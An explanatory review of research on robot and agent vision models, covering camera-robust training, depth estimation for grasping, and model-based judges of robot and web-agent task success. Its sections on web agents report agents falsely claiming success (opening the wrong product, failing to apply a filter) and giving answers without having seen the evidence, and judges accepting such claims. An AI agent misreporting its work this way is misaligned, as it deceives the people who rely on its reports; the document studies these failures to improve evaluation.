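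Training on many viewpoints in advance avoids that problem. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, rendered the same simulated moments from a normal and a moved camera. Since only the camera differs, the right movement is the same for both images. They therefore added a penalty for disagreement to the usual training loss:

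loss = usual loss + λ‖v′ − v‖²,

where *v* and *v′* are the refinements that the action expert predicts from the two images, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They masked the wrist camera throughout, so the policy couldn't fall back on a view that hadn't changed.

After training on images from one fixed camera, π0.5 succeeded in 16.8% of simulated tasks when the camera moved. Training on both views raised success to 79.8% with the usual loss and to 87.2% with an added penalty that compared the two views of the same moment. Success fell to 25.8% when the penalty compared images of different moments, so its benefit depends on matching the images correctly.

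The evaluation used the same range of camera positions as the training. When Huang and colleagues left part of that range out of training, the penalty still helped with unfamiliar distances, rotations and positions around the table. At an unfamiliar camera height, it did worse than the usual loss, and success with the normal camera also fell. Cui and colleagues found a similar limit in a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus's changes. It performed much better than the original with a moved or turned scene camera, but no better with a shifted wrist camera or a badly calibrated arm.

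Huang and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot, using three tasks filmed with three cameras at once. From those camera positions, the robot succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts with the usual loss and 79 with the added penalty. From three new positions, it succeeded 48 times with the usual loss and 67 times with the penalty. The gain varied by task. With the penalty, the robot closed a laptop lid in all 30 attempts from the new positions, but it took headphones off a stand in only 14 of 30, up from 5 with the usual loss. Most of the remaining failures happened as the gripper approached the thin headband. The new camera positions partly hid the headband, and a small error in the angle of approach spoiled the grasp.

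## How well do models judge depth and distance for a robot's grasp?

To pick up a cup, a robot's hand has to reach the right point in three dimensions, but a photograph directly records only two. The third is depth, the distance from the camera. VLMs now locate objects within an image fairly well, but their depth estimates are often too inaccurate to guide a grasp. How much this matters depends on the robot, because many policies output movements without estimating distance.

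### Why one image does not fix scale

In a simple camera model, an object of width *W* at distance *Z* has a width in the image of

w = f · W / Z

pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. Doubling both *W* and *Z* leaves *w* unchanged. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a mug 8 cm wide at 60 cm and a giant mug 16 cm wide at 120 cm both appear 80 pixels wide.

An object's distance can be calculated if its real size is known. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a mug that is 8 cm wide and spans 80 pixels is 600 × 8 / 80 = 60 cm away. Camera parameters such as the focal length aren't enough on their own, because they only convert each pixel into a direction, and a small nearby mug and a giant distant one can lie in the same direction.

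A second view lets the robot determine the scale only if it knows how far apart the two viewpoints are. If two side-by-side cameras are *b* apart and an object shifts by *d* pixels between their images, its distance is *Z* = *f* · *b* / *d*. For cameras 5 cm apart, the mug at 60 cm shifts by 50 pixels, and an error of one pixel in that shift changes the estimated distance by about 1.2 cm.

A depth camera measures distance directly, but not reliably on every surface. In *Pumpire*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked one against a tape measure in 100 indoor and outdoor scenes. In the 76 scenes where its readings agreed from frame to frame, its estimate of the distance between two stickers was off by 3.8% on average. In the other 24, the average error was more than eight times the true distance. Transparent, reflective and thin objects can all cause such failures. Some gap between the two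 groups was inevitable, because the team sorted the scenes by the camera's own stability. MoGe-3, a model that estimates geometry from a single image, was off by 27.5% in the 24 unstable scenes and 29.2% in the other 76.

Such specialised models tend to get the shape of a scene right and its scale wrong. In one test in *What the Averages Hide* (2026), the depths estimated by MoGe-2, an earlier version, were off by 10.3% on average, but by 3.5% when the comparison ignored overall scale. Supplying the camera parameters did not change the 10.3% error. In driving scenes in *UniMetric* (2026), multiplying one model's depths by a single factor, fitted to the true depths, cut the average error from 97.9% to 8.7%.

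### A grasp with a 5% error

Suppose an object is 60 cm from the camera and the model's depth estimate is 5% too high. The hand then aims 3 cm too far away. It also aims too far to the side, because the sideways position depends on depth:

X = Z · u / f,

where *u* is the object's distance from the image centre in pixels. If *u* is 200 and the focal length is 600, the object is really 20 cm to the side. With a depth of 63 cm, the formula gives 21 cm. A gripper that opens to 8 cm has 1 cm to spare on each side of a 6 cm object, so this error uses up the whole margin.

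Pointing errors do less harm at this range. If the model places the object 5 pixels too far to the right in the image, the hand is off by only half a centimetre. If the robot first turns its camera to centre the object in the image, *u* is zero and the depth error no longer shifts the hand sideways, though the hand's target is still 3 cm too far away.

### Current models on single images

*BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 VLMs on photographs of household and industrial objects. Each photograph came with a description such as "the biggest mug", and the model had to give a box around the object. The box was a rectangle in the image in one task and a three-dimensional box in the other, for which the model also received the camera parameters. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best on both tasks, scoring 72.6% with rectangles and 12.4% with three-dimensional boxes.

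The 3D task was harder than the image task, even though its scoring was more lenient. Both scores depend on overlap, the area or volume that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total they cover together. The image task used overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, and the 3D task used 5% to 50%. If a 10 cm cube is straight in front of the camera, a predicted box of the right size and orientation that is 3 cm too far away overlaps the true box by 54% and passes every 3D threshold. A box 10 cm too far away doesn't overlap it at all.

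Hodan and colleagues found that the predicted boxes were usually centred on the right object in the image but often off in depth by more than the object's size. A robot arm that reached for the middle of such a box would miss the object or push into it.

Only the Gemini and Qwen families document a format for 3D boxes, so some of the other models may have lost points because they were unfamiliar with the format. That doesn't explain the best score, which comes from a Gemini model. Hodan and colleagues expect that knowing typical object sizes could resolve most of the ambiguity. This seems more promising for mugs than for machine parts, which come in many sizes.

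### Calling a tool to measure

Several benchmarks score distance estimates by mean relative accuracy (MRA). For an estimate *x̂* of a true value *x*,

MRA = (1/10) Σ 1[ |x̂ − x| / x < 1 − θ ], for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95.

The formula compares the estimate's error with ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, and the score is the share of tolerances met. An estimate of 112 cm for a true distance of 100 cm is off by 12%, so it meets eight tolerances and scores 0.8. An estimate off by more than 50% scores zero. An estimate off by 7% would ruin the grasp above but still scores 0.9, so a high MRA doesn't mean a robot can use the estimates for grasping.

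*Seeing Is Not Measuring* (Grange and Glantz, 2026) used this measure on small Qwen3.5 models. The models had to estimate the distance between two objects from frames of an indoor video in the ARKitScenes collection. The 401 questions came from *ReVSI* (2026), a benchmark built because the 3D annotations behind earlier tests often didn't match what was visible in the frames.

The model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.46, the one with 2 billion scored 0.21, and the one with 0.8 billion scored 0.00. Answers without a usable number also score zero, so the smaller models may have failed partly because they didn't answer in the required form. The largest model scored 0.29 without any images, so it could guess many distances roughly from the objects' names. Adding the camera parameters to its prompt as text lowered its score from 0.46 to 0.17.

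Grange and Glantz then gave the largest model a set of geometry tools. When the model names an object, a detector returns a 3D box around it. A second tool uses the recorded camera position to place both objects' boxes in one map of the room, and a third calculates the gap between their surfaces. The model only chooses which tool to call and for which object, so it does no arithmetic.

| Source of the boxes | Distance between objects (MRA) | Object size (MRA) |
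| --- | --- | --- |
| No tools, model answers from the images | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| OVMono3D detector | 0.26 | not reported |
| Cube R-CNN detector | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Flat detector plus estimated depth | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| WildDet3D detector | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| True boxes | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The model was nearly always right when given true boxes, which shows that it could call the tools correctly, so the result depended on the detector. The best one raised the distance score considerably, but the other three sources made the model less accurate than it was with no tools. One estimate from the flat detector and depth model was off by more than 10 kilometres. Size estimates barely improved even with the best detector, whose median error on an object's longest side was 14.3%. Its distances across a room were still off by 48 cm on average.

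The model also sometimes failed to use a tool when it needed one. On questions about whether an object would be to the left, right or behind someone standing in the room, it answered from the image alone 23% of the time.

Some of the improvement may not come from the tools. Grange and Glantz used the true boxes to pick the frame in which each object was most visible, which a robot couldn't do. The model without tools had to search 16 frames itself. WildDet3D had also trained on other rooms from the same collection.

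### The same wrong answer from every side

A robot could check a VLM's estimate of the distance between two objects by moving its camera and asking again. That distance is the same from every viewpoint, so a model that measures correctly will give the same answer each time. But a model that answers "2 metres" for every image will also pass this check, so consistent answers aren't necessarily correct.

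Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, tried to separate these cases. They chose 176 pairs of objects or regions in indoor and street scenes, showed models each pair from two to ten viewpoints, and asked for the distance each time, for a total of 1,308 questions. They measured accuracy and how often a model repeated the same number across the whole test. They call a model evidence-insensitive if its answers stay the same and wrong while the view changes.

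The most common answer made up 40% of the replies from Qwen2-VL-7B and 56% of those from a version of LLaVA-1.6. No pair accounted for more than ten questions, so repeated correct answers for the same pair can't explain this. For ZoeDepth, a depth-estimation model that doesn't use language, the most common answer made up only 1%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a language model tends to give round numbers while ZoeDepth calculates distances to many decimal places.

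Bhat and Yamasaki also compared the models' internal states for views that had led to the same answer. The states hardly changed with the view in SpatialRGPT, a VLM trained on spatial questions, but they did change in Qwen2-VL-7B. A model that had correctly measured the distance from both sides would also show such a change, so it isn't a fault in itself.

ZoeDepth, a geometry model, had an average error of 4.59 metres, against 6.22 for InternVL3-8B, the best general VLM. Most of this lead came from street scenes, where ZoeDepth was off by 8.10 metres and InternVL3-8B by an estimated 16.7. Indoors, where most robot arms work, ZoeDepth had no advantage, with an estimated error of about 3.6 metres against 3.2 for InternVL3-8B. These estimates are derived from the published averages and assume that every question counted equally. All the VLMs were fairly small open models that newer ones have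 since overtaken.

### Depth and the gap between objects

A robot placing a cup between two plates needs to know the gap between the plates and their distance from the camera. *Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both kinds of measurement, using photographs of rooms. Each question gave the measurements of a few objects in the picture and asked for a measurement of another. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5-mini had an MRA of 58.9 for depth and 22.7 for the distance between objects. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.6 and 18.9. People scored about the same on both, at 76.3 and 79.4. Both models are small and date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's best models would do.

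Part of the difference arises because small, separate errors in two depths can produce a large error in the gap between them. Suppose one object is 60 cm from the camera and another is 10 cm behind it. If a model places the first 5% too far away and the second 5% too near, it puts them at 63 and 66.5 cm. The gap shrinks from 10 cm to 3.5 cm, an error of 65%, which scores zero. An error of scale shared by both objects does much less harm. If the model had placed both 5% too far away, the gap would be 10.5 cm, an error of only 5%.

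The reference measurements in the question may not help much, even though they should fix the scale. Xi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B for the task, and it scored 47.6 overall with no reference measurements and 48.6 with four. Open models often compared the sizes of two objects in pixels without allowing for perspective. If a laptop is 60 cm away and a cup is 120 cm away, each centimetre of the cup covers half as many pixels as a centimetre of the laptop, so this method estimates the cup at half its real size. Xi and colleagues' training raised the score for depth from 44.9 to 65.7, but the score for distance between objects fell from 21.1 to 19.8.

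### Robots that act on a stated point

A VLM's distance errors do the most harm when a separate program moves the arm to a point the VLM specifies. *SpatialPoint* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built from Qwen3-VL-4B. The model receives an instruction, a photograph and a depth map, which is an image in which each pixel holds a distance. It then gives a position in the photograph and a depth in millimetres. The point may be on a surface, such as the handle of a mug, or in empty space, such as a spot above a basket where the robot should release an object.

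Zhu and colleagues trained versions of their system with and without the depth map. For points on surfaces, the full system chose a correct place in the image 79.0% of the time, and its depth was off by 1.7 cm on average. The better of two versions without a depth map chose a correct place 69.8% of the time, and its depth was off by 19.2 cm on average. After one round of training, 13.0% of the full system's points in empty space matched both the direction in the instruction and the distance to within 5 cm, compared with 1.8% without the depth map.

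A depth error of 19 cm would make almost any grasp fail. The 1.7 cm figure measures agreement with estimated depths rather than real-world accuracy, because the depth maps in this test were estimated from single photographs and the answers were scored against the same estimates. If a map placed the whole table 10% too far away, a model that copied the depth from it would still get a perfect score. The comparison shows that a VLM can read a depth map and combine it with an instruction, which is useful for a robot with a good depth camera.

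The team also used the system on real robots, which grasped boxes, fetched a drink carton and rearranged packages on a shelf. They reported no success rates for these demonstrations and no runs without depth for comparison.

### Policies that output movements directly

A VLA doesn't have to state a distance, and it may correct a poor first estimate as new camera frames arrive. Better spatial judgement in the backbone doesn't guarantee better control, since the additional training in VLM4VLA didn't improve the robot policies.

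In *DepthVLA*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) got better results from a VLA by adding a separate network trained to estimate depth from ordinary camera images. They rebuilt π0, an existing VLA, and tested it with and without the depth network. The action expert could use that network's internal features at every layer. Real-robot scores are the share of steps completed within each task, and simulation scores are the share of tasks completed.

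| Test | Without depth network (%) | With depth network (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real two-armed robot, average of three tasks | 65.0 | 78.5 |
| Simpler: stack blocks | 30.0 | 62.5 |
| Simpler: pick up an eggplant | 59.2 | 89.2 |
| Simpler: move a carrot | 64.2 | 71.7 |
| Simpler: move a spoon | 81.7 | 75.8 |
| LIBERO, average of 40 tasks | 93.6 | 94.9 |

The gains were largest on tasks where position matters most. On the real robot, the depth network helped with stacking blocks and with putting food into a microwave without hitting the door, but it made little difference when the robot tidied pens, headphones and a book from a desk. The real-robot tests had only 20 runs per task, and the LIBERO difference of 26 successes in 2,000 attempts could be chance.

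The extra network added 600 million parameters, but size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Without prior training on depth, the same design averaged 51.0% on the four Simpler tasks, below the 58.8% for the policy with no depth network. The full system averaged 74.8%.

It is less clear that the policy needed distances in centimetres. The depth network trained with the loss

loss = √( mean(y²) − ½ · mean(y)² ),

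where *y* is the logarithm of the estimated depth minus the logarithm of the true depth, and the means run over all pixels. If every depth is too large by the same factor, *y* is the same everywhere and the loss is about 0.71 times its size. Without the second term, it would be the full size. The formula therefore penalises errors of overall scale less than errors of shape. The policy might have benefited mainly from clearer edges and a better sense of which object was in front.

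Exact depth didn't help in the one test that supplied it. When Yuan and colleagues gave the depth network the simulator's true depths on LIBERO, success was 93.3%, about the same as without the network. They suggest that the policy relied too heavily on the supplied depth and made less use of its other inputs. The policy also may not need better depth for LIBERO's tasks, since it already succeeds 94% of the time. The depth network still struggles with tiny edges, plain surfaces, and reflective or transparent objects, so it may give little help to a robot reaching for a drinking glass.

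## Can a model tell from a recording whether a task was done?

A robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts, and watching them all is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often give the recordings to a VLM and ask whether each attempt succeeded. They use the answers to rank robot policies, select training data, reward a policy during training, or decide whether the robot should try again. Developers of web and desktop agents do the same. A program could instead check the files or settings an agent changed, but someone would have to write one for each task. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) calls this infeasible for its varied tasks and uses a model-based judge instead.

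A judge of robot attempts typically receives the instruction and a video or a series of still frames. A judge of web agents may receive much more. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the judge gets the goal, every action with the agent's stated reason, the first and last screenshots, and the accessibility tree of the final page. The agent's reasons help the judge follow the run, but they also pass on the agent's errors about what was on the screen.

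### Robot attempts from fourteen sources

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026) tested how well 13 models judge whether a robot's attempt at a task succeeded. The 2,197 attempts came from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and 2 simulated. The tasks include picking and placing objects, kitchen chores, clipping cables and assembling parts. The robots failed in 1,176 attempts and succeeded in 1,021. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and most of the rest were staged by a person or constructed from existing recordings. The team used each source's own labels, inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand, and replaced those whose labels looked wrong or ambiguous.

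Six of the models are general VLMs, two were trained for robot work, and five were fine-tuned to detect robot failures. Each model saw the instruction and the recording and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing gives 0.50. The average covers 13 of the 14 sources because the other one contains only failures.

| Model | Type | Average | RoboFAC (household tasks) | REASSEMBLE (assembly) |
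| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | general | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | general | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | failure detector | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | failure detector | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | robot work | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
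| ViFailback-8B | failure detector | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | robot work | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | general | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | failure detector | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | failure detector | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got roughly one verdict in four wrong. It agreed with people much more often as the judge in *BabyVision*, where it had a marked solution to compare answers against, which a robot recording doesn't provide. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025 and wasn't Google's largest model. The team tested none of the frontier models of autumn 2026, which may well score above 0.77.

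The specialised detectors did worse than every general model except the smallest. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7%. On a balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures (100%) and on successes (6.7%), was therefore about 53%.

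Navasardyan and colleagues also ran the general models that the five detectors were built from, using the same prompts and inputs. All five detectors scored lower than their base models, two of them by 0.003 or less. Guardian scored higher than its base model on the two sources from its own developers but lower on the other eleven (0.596 against 0.639). The extra training seems to have taught it features of its developers' recordings more than a general way to recognise failure.

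### Visible motion and physical contact

No model scored above 0.60 on the assembly recordings, in which people steer a robot arm to insert, twist and remove parts on a standard task board. (Gemma reached 0.61 in a later run with different settings.) The team attributes the low scores to the models' difficulty with outcomes that depend on physical contact. The models do well when the outcome depends on which object moved where. The final frame clearly shows that a robot put the wrong fruit in a bowl, but when a peg stops just short of its seat or a gripper closes on nothing, the mistake may be visible in only a few dozen pixels.

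The models scored low on assembly, but the reason is less certain. Contact is one possible cause. The parts are also small, and judging them may require knowledge of the board. Navasardyan and colleagues didn't sort the recordings by the kind of evidence they require. They reviewed a small share of the errors, mostly Gemma's because its reasoning is readable, and didn't follow a fixed procedure.

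Those errors also suggest that Gemma is biased towards judging attempts successful. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma's reasoning still described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In another, a gripper reaches for grapes. They appear to be between the jaws from one side, but the other two camera views show them still on the table. Gemma was given all three views and judged the attempt successful. Sometimes its reasoning included the right doubt, such as whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its opening, but Gemma then declared success without resolving it.

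Some scores fit this pattern. In one source, made up of 30 failed kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 Flash approved 18 and Gemma approved 8. But not all the models have this bias, since RoboFAC-7B rejected almost everything.

More reasoning may not help. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. This comparison can't establish the conclusion in the paper's abstract that increasing the reasoning effort doesn't reduce the bias, because a difficult recording could cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Testing that conclusion would require having Gemma judge the same recordings at several levels of effort. The comparison does make it unlikely that Gemma errs mainly because it reasons too little about hard cases.

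### Cropping to the decisive region

When a camera films the whole workspace, the region that shows whether the task was done takes up few pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore crop the frames before judging them. A model sees the instruction and four frames from the recording, but isn't told whether the attempt succeeded. It draws one rectangle around the region that should show the outcome. The software crops the fixed cameras' frames to that rectangle and passes them to the judge, along with uncropped frames from moving cameras, such as those on the robot's wrist.

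With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised the average score from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only 63 out of roughly 2,170. SimplerEnv, a simulated source with a wide view of the scene, accounts for 32 of that gain. On PhAIL, which shows real robots moving items between bins, cropping corrected three verdicts and made nine wrong. The assembly score rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

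Removing irrelevant parts of the scene, rather than showing more detail, seems to explain most of the gain, much as it did when *AdaGround* cropped screenshots. With rectangles drawn by Gemini, cropping the frames raised Gemma's score from 0.768 to 0.787. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle while keeping the frame at its original size raised it to 0.784, and enlarging the crop to the size of the original frame raised it to only 0.774.

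### What joint sensors and cameras reveal

A robot also has joint sensors that measure its movements. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) tested in simulation whether these sensors can reveal a silent failure, which is an attempt that the robot's own check wrongly records as a success. In one task, two robot arms passed a cube between them, and in the second they inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi slightly shifted the objects and varied their friction so that some attempts failed, then kept 500 attempts per task that had passed a simple check based on the robot's movements. According to the simulator, 47.6% of these cube transfers and 31.8% of these insertions had failed.

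He then trained two detectors to find the false successes. One used the speeds of the arms' 12 joints during the attempt. The other used the object's position and visible area in the final camera image.

| Detector | Share of failed cube transfers caught (%) | Share of failed insertions caught (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint speeds | 97.2 | 64.6 |
| Final camera image | 98.6 | 93.8 |

For insertions, the detector using joint speeds also rejected 18.6% of the real successes, while the one using the image rejected 1.0%. A robot arm can follow nearly the same path whether or not the peg ends up in the socket, so its joint speeds are weak evidence of the outcome.

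Even the results for joint speeds are probably too good. The simulator had no sensor noise, and the detector relied on differences of about one part in a thousand, which noise would hide on a real robot. The script controlling the arms also used the peg's true position to adjust the movement, so the joint speeds contained information that another controller might not have provided.

The success of Bedi's visual detector shows that the final image contained enough information to tell whether the task was done, but not that a VLM could do the same. The detector is a small program that finds the object by its colour and was trained on this exact task and viewpoint. The failed pegs also weren't seated near the socket, which may be easier to see than a peg that stops a millimetre short.

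### Recordings of web agents

The main early test of judges for computer use is *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, April 2025). It contains 1,302 runs by four agents on shopping sites, forums, business software and the open web. Experts labelled each run, and two of them agreed on 89.3% of a subset. The paper compares the verdicts of 12 judges with these labels.

The main score was precision, the share of runs the judge accepted that had succeeded. GPT-4o, given the final page's accessibility tree, had the highest precision at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed. Its recall, the share of successful runs it accepted, was 83.1%.

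These figures can't be compared directly with FailBench's balanced accuracies, because precision depends on the share of runs that succeed. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used a sample of 292 AgentRewardBench runs, of which 32% had succeeded. If the same share held for all the runs, GPT-4o would have wrongly accepted about 17% of the failures, and its balanced accuracy would be about 0.83. A precision of 70% therefore doesn't mean that judging web agents is harder than judging robots. Still, about 30% of the runs labelled as successes would be failures, which matters if someone later trains an agent on them.

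The judge accepted many failed tasks because it relied on the agent's own account. A user asked one agent to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had chosen the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then reported success, and the judge accepted the report. The judge could err even when the agent's report was accurate. An agent that had to buy cereal put it in the basket and reported that it had found the cereal, and the judge concluded that the purchase was complete.

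Lù and colleagues also varied the evidence given to GPT-4o mini, a smaller judge.

| Evidence about the final page | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.7 | 73.9 |
| Screenshot | 64.5 | 78.3 |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5 | 86.1 |
| Both | 62.1 | 81.7 |

The judge did only slightly worse without a screenshot of the final page than with one. It must have based most of its verdicts on the list of actions and the agent's stated reasons, so a judge may make little use of a screenshot it is given.

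### Choosing which screenshots to judge

A final screenshot may show the right product without showing whether the agent set the required price limit several pages earlier. Giving the judge every screenshot creates another problem, because a long run can have over a hundred. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, designed a judge called WebJudge to deal with both problems. It works in three steps:

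1. A model reads the task and lists the requirements that the agent has to meet, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. The software keeps the screenshots that score above a threshold.
3. The model gives a verdict based on the task, the requirements, the action history and the selected screenshots.

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final message. Xue and colleagues found that these messages often contained invented claims, which caused an earlier judge that included them to accept many failed tasks as done.

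The test of WebJudge used 300 tasks on live websites, each attempted by six agents. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with human labels on 85.7% of the runs, compared with 79.5% for a method that used only the final screenshot and 78.7% for the earlier judge, which used all the screenshots. On long runs, agreement stayed fairly high for WebJudge but fell for the other two methods.

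On AgentRewardBench, WebJudge raised precision to 82.0% but in doing so rejected many more successes. For example, experts judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 55.1% of its WebArena tasks, while WebJudge counted 33.3% as completed. *To Jev or Not to Jev* found a similar trade-off in several newer language models that saw the accessibility tree but no screenshots. Their precision was 77% to 89%, and their recall was 35% to 65%.

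A stricter judge isn't necessarily better at telling success from failure, so *SeekJudge* (2026) compares judges at the same rate of false acceptances. At a matched rate on AgentRewardBench, SeekJudge found 70% of the successes and another judge, CUAJudge, found 54%, so SeekJudge separates successes from failures better. The highest figures come from *CUA-Universe* (2026), in which people confirmed 475 of 480 runs that a judge had accepted. Those runs used CUA-Universe's own 16 applications, so the judge may do worse on unfamiliar software.

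The human labels also contain errors. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench had labelled as successes and rejected 8. In one of the rejected runs, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. The 30 runs weren't a random sample of all the successes, so the benchmark's overall error rate could be quite different. Still, some verdicts that count as false rejections may be correct.

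### Right answers without evidence

An agent can also give a plausible answer without finding it on the page. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls a run a hallucinated success if the answer seems to complete the task but the agent never saw the evidence it needed. The paper has 220 tasks for real English and Korean websites and lists the evidence that each answer requires. One agent had to recommend a course on Coursera. It chose Google Data Analytics, possibly a good choice, and described it as suitable for beginners, but it had never searched or opened a course page.

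Google's agent gave an answer that looked successful in 83.2% of the tasks. In 48.6% of all tasks, the agent had seen the required evidence and its claims were supported. In 21.8%, it had seen the evidence but made claims that went beyond it. The remaining 12.7% were hallucinated successes, in which the agent had not seen the required evidence. A Qwen model assigned these labels. Three people reviewed 27 of the hallucinated successes and agreed in 25 cases that the required evidence was missing.

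A judge that sees only the final answer would approve all of these runs, so a judge has to check what appeared on the screen. In a method by Nam and colleagues, the judge first writes down the text and visual details in the screenshots, then matches the answer's claims to these notes before giving a verdict. It agreed with people in 89% to 97% of cases, depending on the length of the run, compared with 58% to 72% when the same model judged the screenshots directly.

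But the notes can leave things out. In one case, a product photograph supported the agent's answer, but the judge hadn't recorded the relevant details, so it couldn't use them in its verdict. Chen and colleagues suspected a similar loss of information when models turn shapes into words.

### Checking the result directly

A screenshot may barely show whether an agent saved a file, but a program can open the file and read its contents. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared such checks with a model-based judge on 120 completed runs, using the same checklist for both. The programmed checks matched the human verdict on 113 runs, while the judge matched it on 95. Some failed runs looked roughly correct on the screen, and a terminal window showed only part of the information the judge needed.

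Programmed checks can reject valid solutions that their author didn't expect. In AgentRewardBench, the benchmarks' official rules had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of real successes. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found 35 to 37 false rejections by the OSWorld-Verified checks in its sample and no false acceptances. One check accepted only a few file names and rejected a picture that the agent had saved as "Mount Huashan.jpg".

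In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) wrong. The agent had completed the task in 16 of those runs, and in the other 7 the task was impossible or the environment had broken down. They found no errors in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in a business database. But even if one verdict in ten were wrong, a sample of 24 would contain no errors about 8% of the time. The team didn't review runs scored as successes, so the study doesn't measure how often benchmarks pass runs that failed.

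Screenshots helped to uncover these errors. Two models reviewed all 150 runs, and when Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. A programmed check and a visual judge can therefore correct each other, since the check reads details that aren't visible and the judge can recognise a solution that the check's author didn't foresee.

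Which checks are possible depends on who controls the system.

| Evidence | Where it is available | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshots or video | Wherever someone records the run | Hidden settings, small details, physical contact |
| Files and application settings | Test computers, or a user's own machine with permission | Valid results in an unexpected form |
| Database records | Test websites and a company's own systems | Anything the check's author didn't think to look up |
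| Simulator state | Simulated robots only | Effects that the simulator doesn't model |
| Joint and force sensors | Robots fitted with them | Where an object ended up after the robot let go |

When an agent shops on someone else's website, a judge can't read the shop's database and has to rely on the confirmation page or a later email. Writing checks automatically would take less work than writing them by hand, but it introduces errors. In *SCALECUA* (2026), automatically written checks agreed with experts on 82.5% of 160 runs, no better than some of the visual judges, although those were tested on different tasks.

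Real robots usually have no check equivalent to opening the file. Force sensors might detect whether a peg has reached the bottom of its socket, and four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound. The tested models received neither, so FailBench doesn't show whether this information would improve their near-chance accuracy on assembly. Bedi added force data to his joint-speed detector and found no measurable improvement, but he tested this only in a simulation of two tasks.

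## What do models miss when they grade images and image descriptions?

Model-based judges also grade captions and other text that models write about images, as well as images that models generate from written prompts. Developers use these grades to rank models and train new ones. The judge still has to notice small details, although it doesn't have to search a long recording.

### One wrong caption in three formats

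Suppose a photograph shows cupcakes with pink frosting and rainbow sprinkles, and a model's otherwise accurate description gives them chocolate sprinkles.

In single scoring, the judge receives the photograph, the question and the description, and returns a score. Nothing in that input points to the sprinkles, so the judge may give the incorrect description nine out of ten, the same score it would give a correct one.

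In a comparison, the judge picks the better of two descriptions. If they differ only in the word "rainbow", the difference shows the judge exactly what to check in the photograph. Descriptions by different models would also differ in wording, length and other facts, which makes the wrong sprinkles easier to overlook.

When scoring against a reference, the judge also receives a correct description. It could find the conflict between "rainbow" and "chocolate" by comparing the two texts, without using the photograph. But someone has to prepare a correct answer for every question.

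### Planting errors to test the judges

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested all three formats. The cupcake example comes from its benchmark, FOCUS, which contains 4,089 altered outputs (1,726 texts and 2,363 images). Of these, 3,097 contain one of 39 kinds of planted error, such as a wrong colour, an invented object or a misspelt sign. The other 992 form a fortieth category of harmless changes, such as paraphrases. People checked every alteration and rejected errors that were too obvious, so the results show how well judges detect subtle errors, not how often they go wrong on ordinary outputs.

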